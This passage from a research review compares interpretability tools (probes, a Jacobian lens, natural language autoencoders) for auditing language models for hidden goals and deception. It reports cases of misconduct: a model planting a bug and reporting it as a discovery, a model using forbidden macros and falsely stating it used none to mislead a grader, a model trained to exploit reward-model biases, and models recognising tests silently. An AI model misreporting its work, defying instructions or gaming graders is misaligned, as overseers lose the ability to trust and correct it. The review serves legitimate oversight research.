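In both tests, the researchers knew which words to count and had a clean model for comparison, but an auditor of a new model might have neither. The basic lens can also rank only single tokens, and a hidden goal might have no one-word name. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise, and the researchers don't know whether those layers contain nothing to read or the lens fails to read it. They also can't make sense of some readouts from later layers. They consider the lens useful for flagging transcripts but don't claim it is sufficient for monitoring.

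Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announces code and an interactive demonstration for open models, so outside researchers can check the method on those models. The audits of Claude are harder to check independently because Claude's weights aren't public.

### Describing hidden states in sentences

A natural language autoencoder can express how concepts relate, because it produces sentences. It consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The first receives a hidden state *h* in place of a word and writes a description of it. The second reads only the description and tries to rebuild *h*. Training reduces the error:

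> error = average of ‖*h* − rebuilt *h*‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries of text, because the descriptions were nonsense without this step. After further training, the rebuilt states accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the original states. Because both copies are nonlinear, they may use information that no linear map can read.

In the test with the rigged tool, the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer instead of the tool's. They mentioned deception only at the point where the model misreported the result. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive. A separate analysis of the model's features supported the claim that it relied on an answer it had already computed.

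They also ran an auditing game with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit reward models. An AI agent had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented biases. Agents with an autoencoder could succeed without seeing any of the model's training data. The researchers had not reliably achieved this with earlier tools, and sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help.

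Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the incriminating documents, did well by searching, and the autoencoder didn't improve their results. The autoencoder did help agents that could search all the training data, because they tended to look in the wrong part. It didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found.

The researchers trained this autoencoder on generic text, but its two halves began as copies of the altered model, so their weights already contained knowledge of the documents. A description that mentions reward-model biases may draw on that knowledge and not only on the hidden state. This matters a lot to an auditor who wants to know what influenced a particular response, but hardly at all to one who only wants to learn what the model knows.

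The choice of layer also affected the result. Autoencoders trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model produced results that referred to individual biases but not to reward models.

The descriptions often made false claims about the text, and further training didn't make these rarer. For a passage on Korean history, one description named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were also more reliable. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but nobody can check a claim about the model's motives that way.

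The method also takes a lot of compute. On Gemma-3-27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 specialised processors. Each description of a hidden state is then about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about five million tokens. By contrast, the Jacobian lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, followed by the output step.

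### What each reader can miss

An auditor who can't describe every token may miss evidence. To look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described 50 randomly chosen tokens from each transcript. They found such signs in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never said that it was being tested. But on the blackmail test, the descriptions revealed less awareness than the model's own words did. The 50 tokens often missed the short passage where the model called the situation a test, and even descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention it.

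| Reader | What it can miss | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | deception unlike its training examples, or in a form that no linear map can read | by detecting a topic or role-play instead |
| Nonlinear probe | deception unlike its training examples | in the same way, with more freedom to learn accidental clues |
| Jacobian lens | routine behaviour, concepts without a one-word name, early layers | by showing a word without showing what it refers to |
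| Natural language autoencoder | tokens and layers that nobody examines, details left out of the description | by inventing details or drawing on knowledge in its own weights |

Another weakness of the lens and the autoencoder is that both depend on putting a hidden state into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model with a planted trigger may be unable to describe the trigger, even when other methods can detect it. A probe doesn't need a name for what it detects, but someone has to supply examples to train it.

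These differences suggest that an auditor can first scan every response with a probe or lens, which takes little compute, and then use an autoencoder to help interpret the few that look suspicious. After that, the auditor needs evidence from outside the readouts, such as the files the model changed or how it behaves when the prompt is different.

### The missing test

None of this work provides a large collection of confirmed cases of deception that arose without anyone training the model to deceive or telling it to, though there are a few candidates. Opus 4.6 planted a software bug and reported it as a discovery. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Mythos Preview used macros after being told not to, and added a line to its script stating that it had used none. The descriptions of its hidden states referred to misleading a grader.

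Anyone can check that the statement about macros was false, but the motive is harder to establish. The counterfactual tests that Smith and colleagues recommend would help. Researchers could repeat the task many times, making it clear in some runs that the grader will inspect the script for macros and in others that nobody will read the statement. If the model made the false statement only when it was likely to be believed, that would be good evidence that it did so strategically.

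A convincing test would need many such cases from different kinds of work, matched with honest reports and honest mistakes on similar tasks. Researchers would fix each probe's threshold and each lens's word list beforehand, and the people interpreting the readouts wouldn't know which transcripts were deceptive. The results would include the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic. Even then, the test would cover only deception that someone had uncovered by other means, and the readouts might be less accurate on deception that nobody had noticed.
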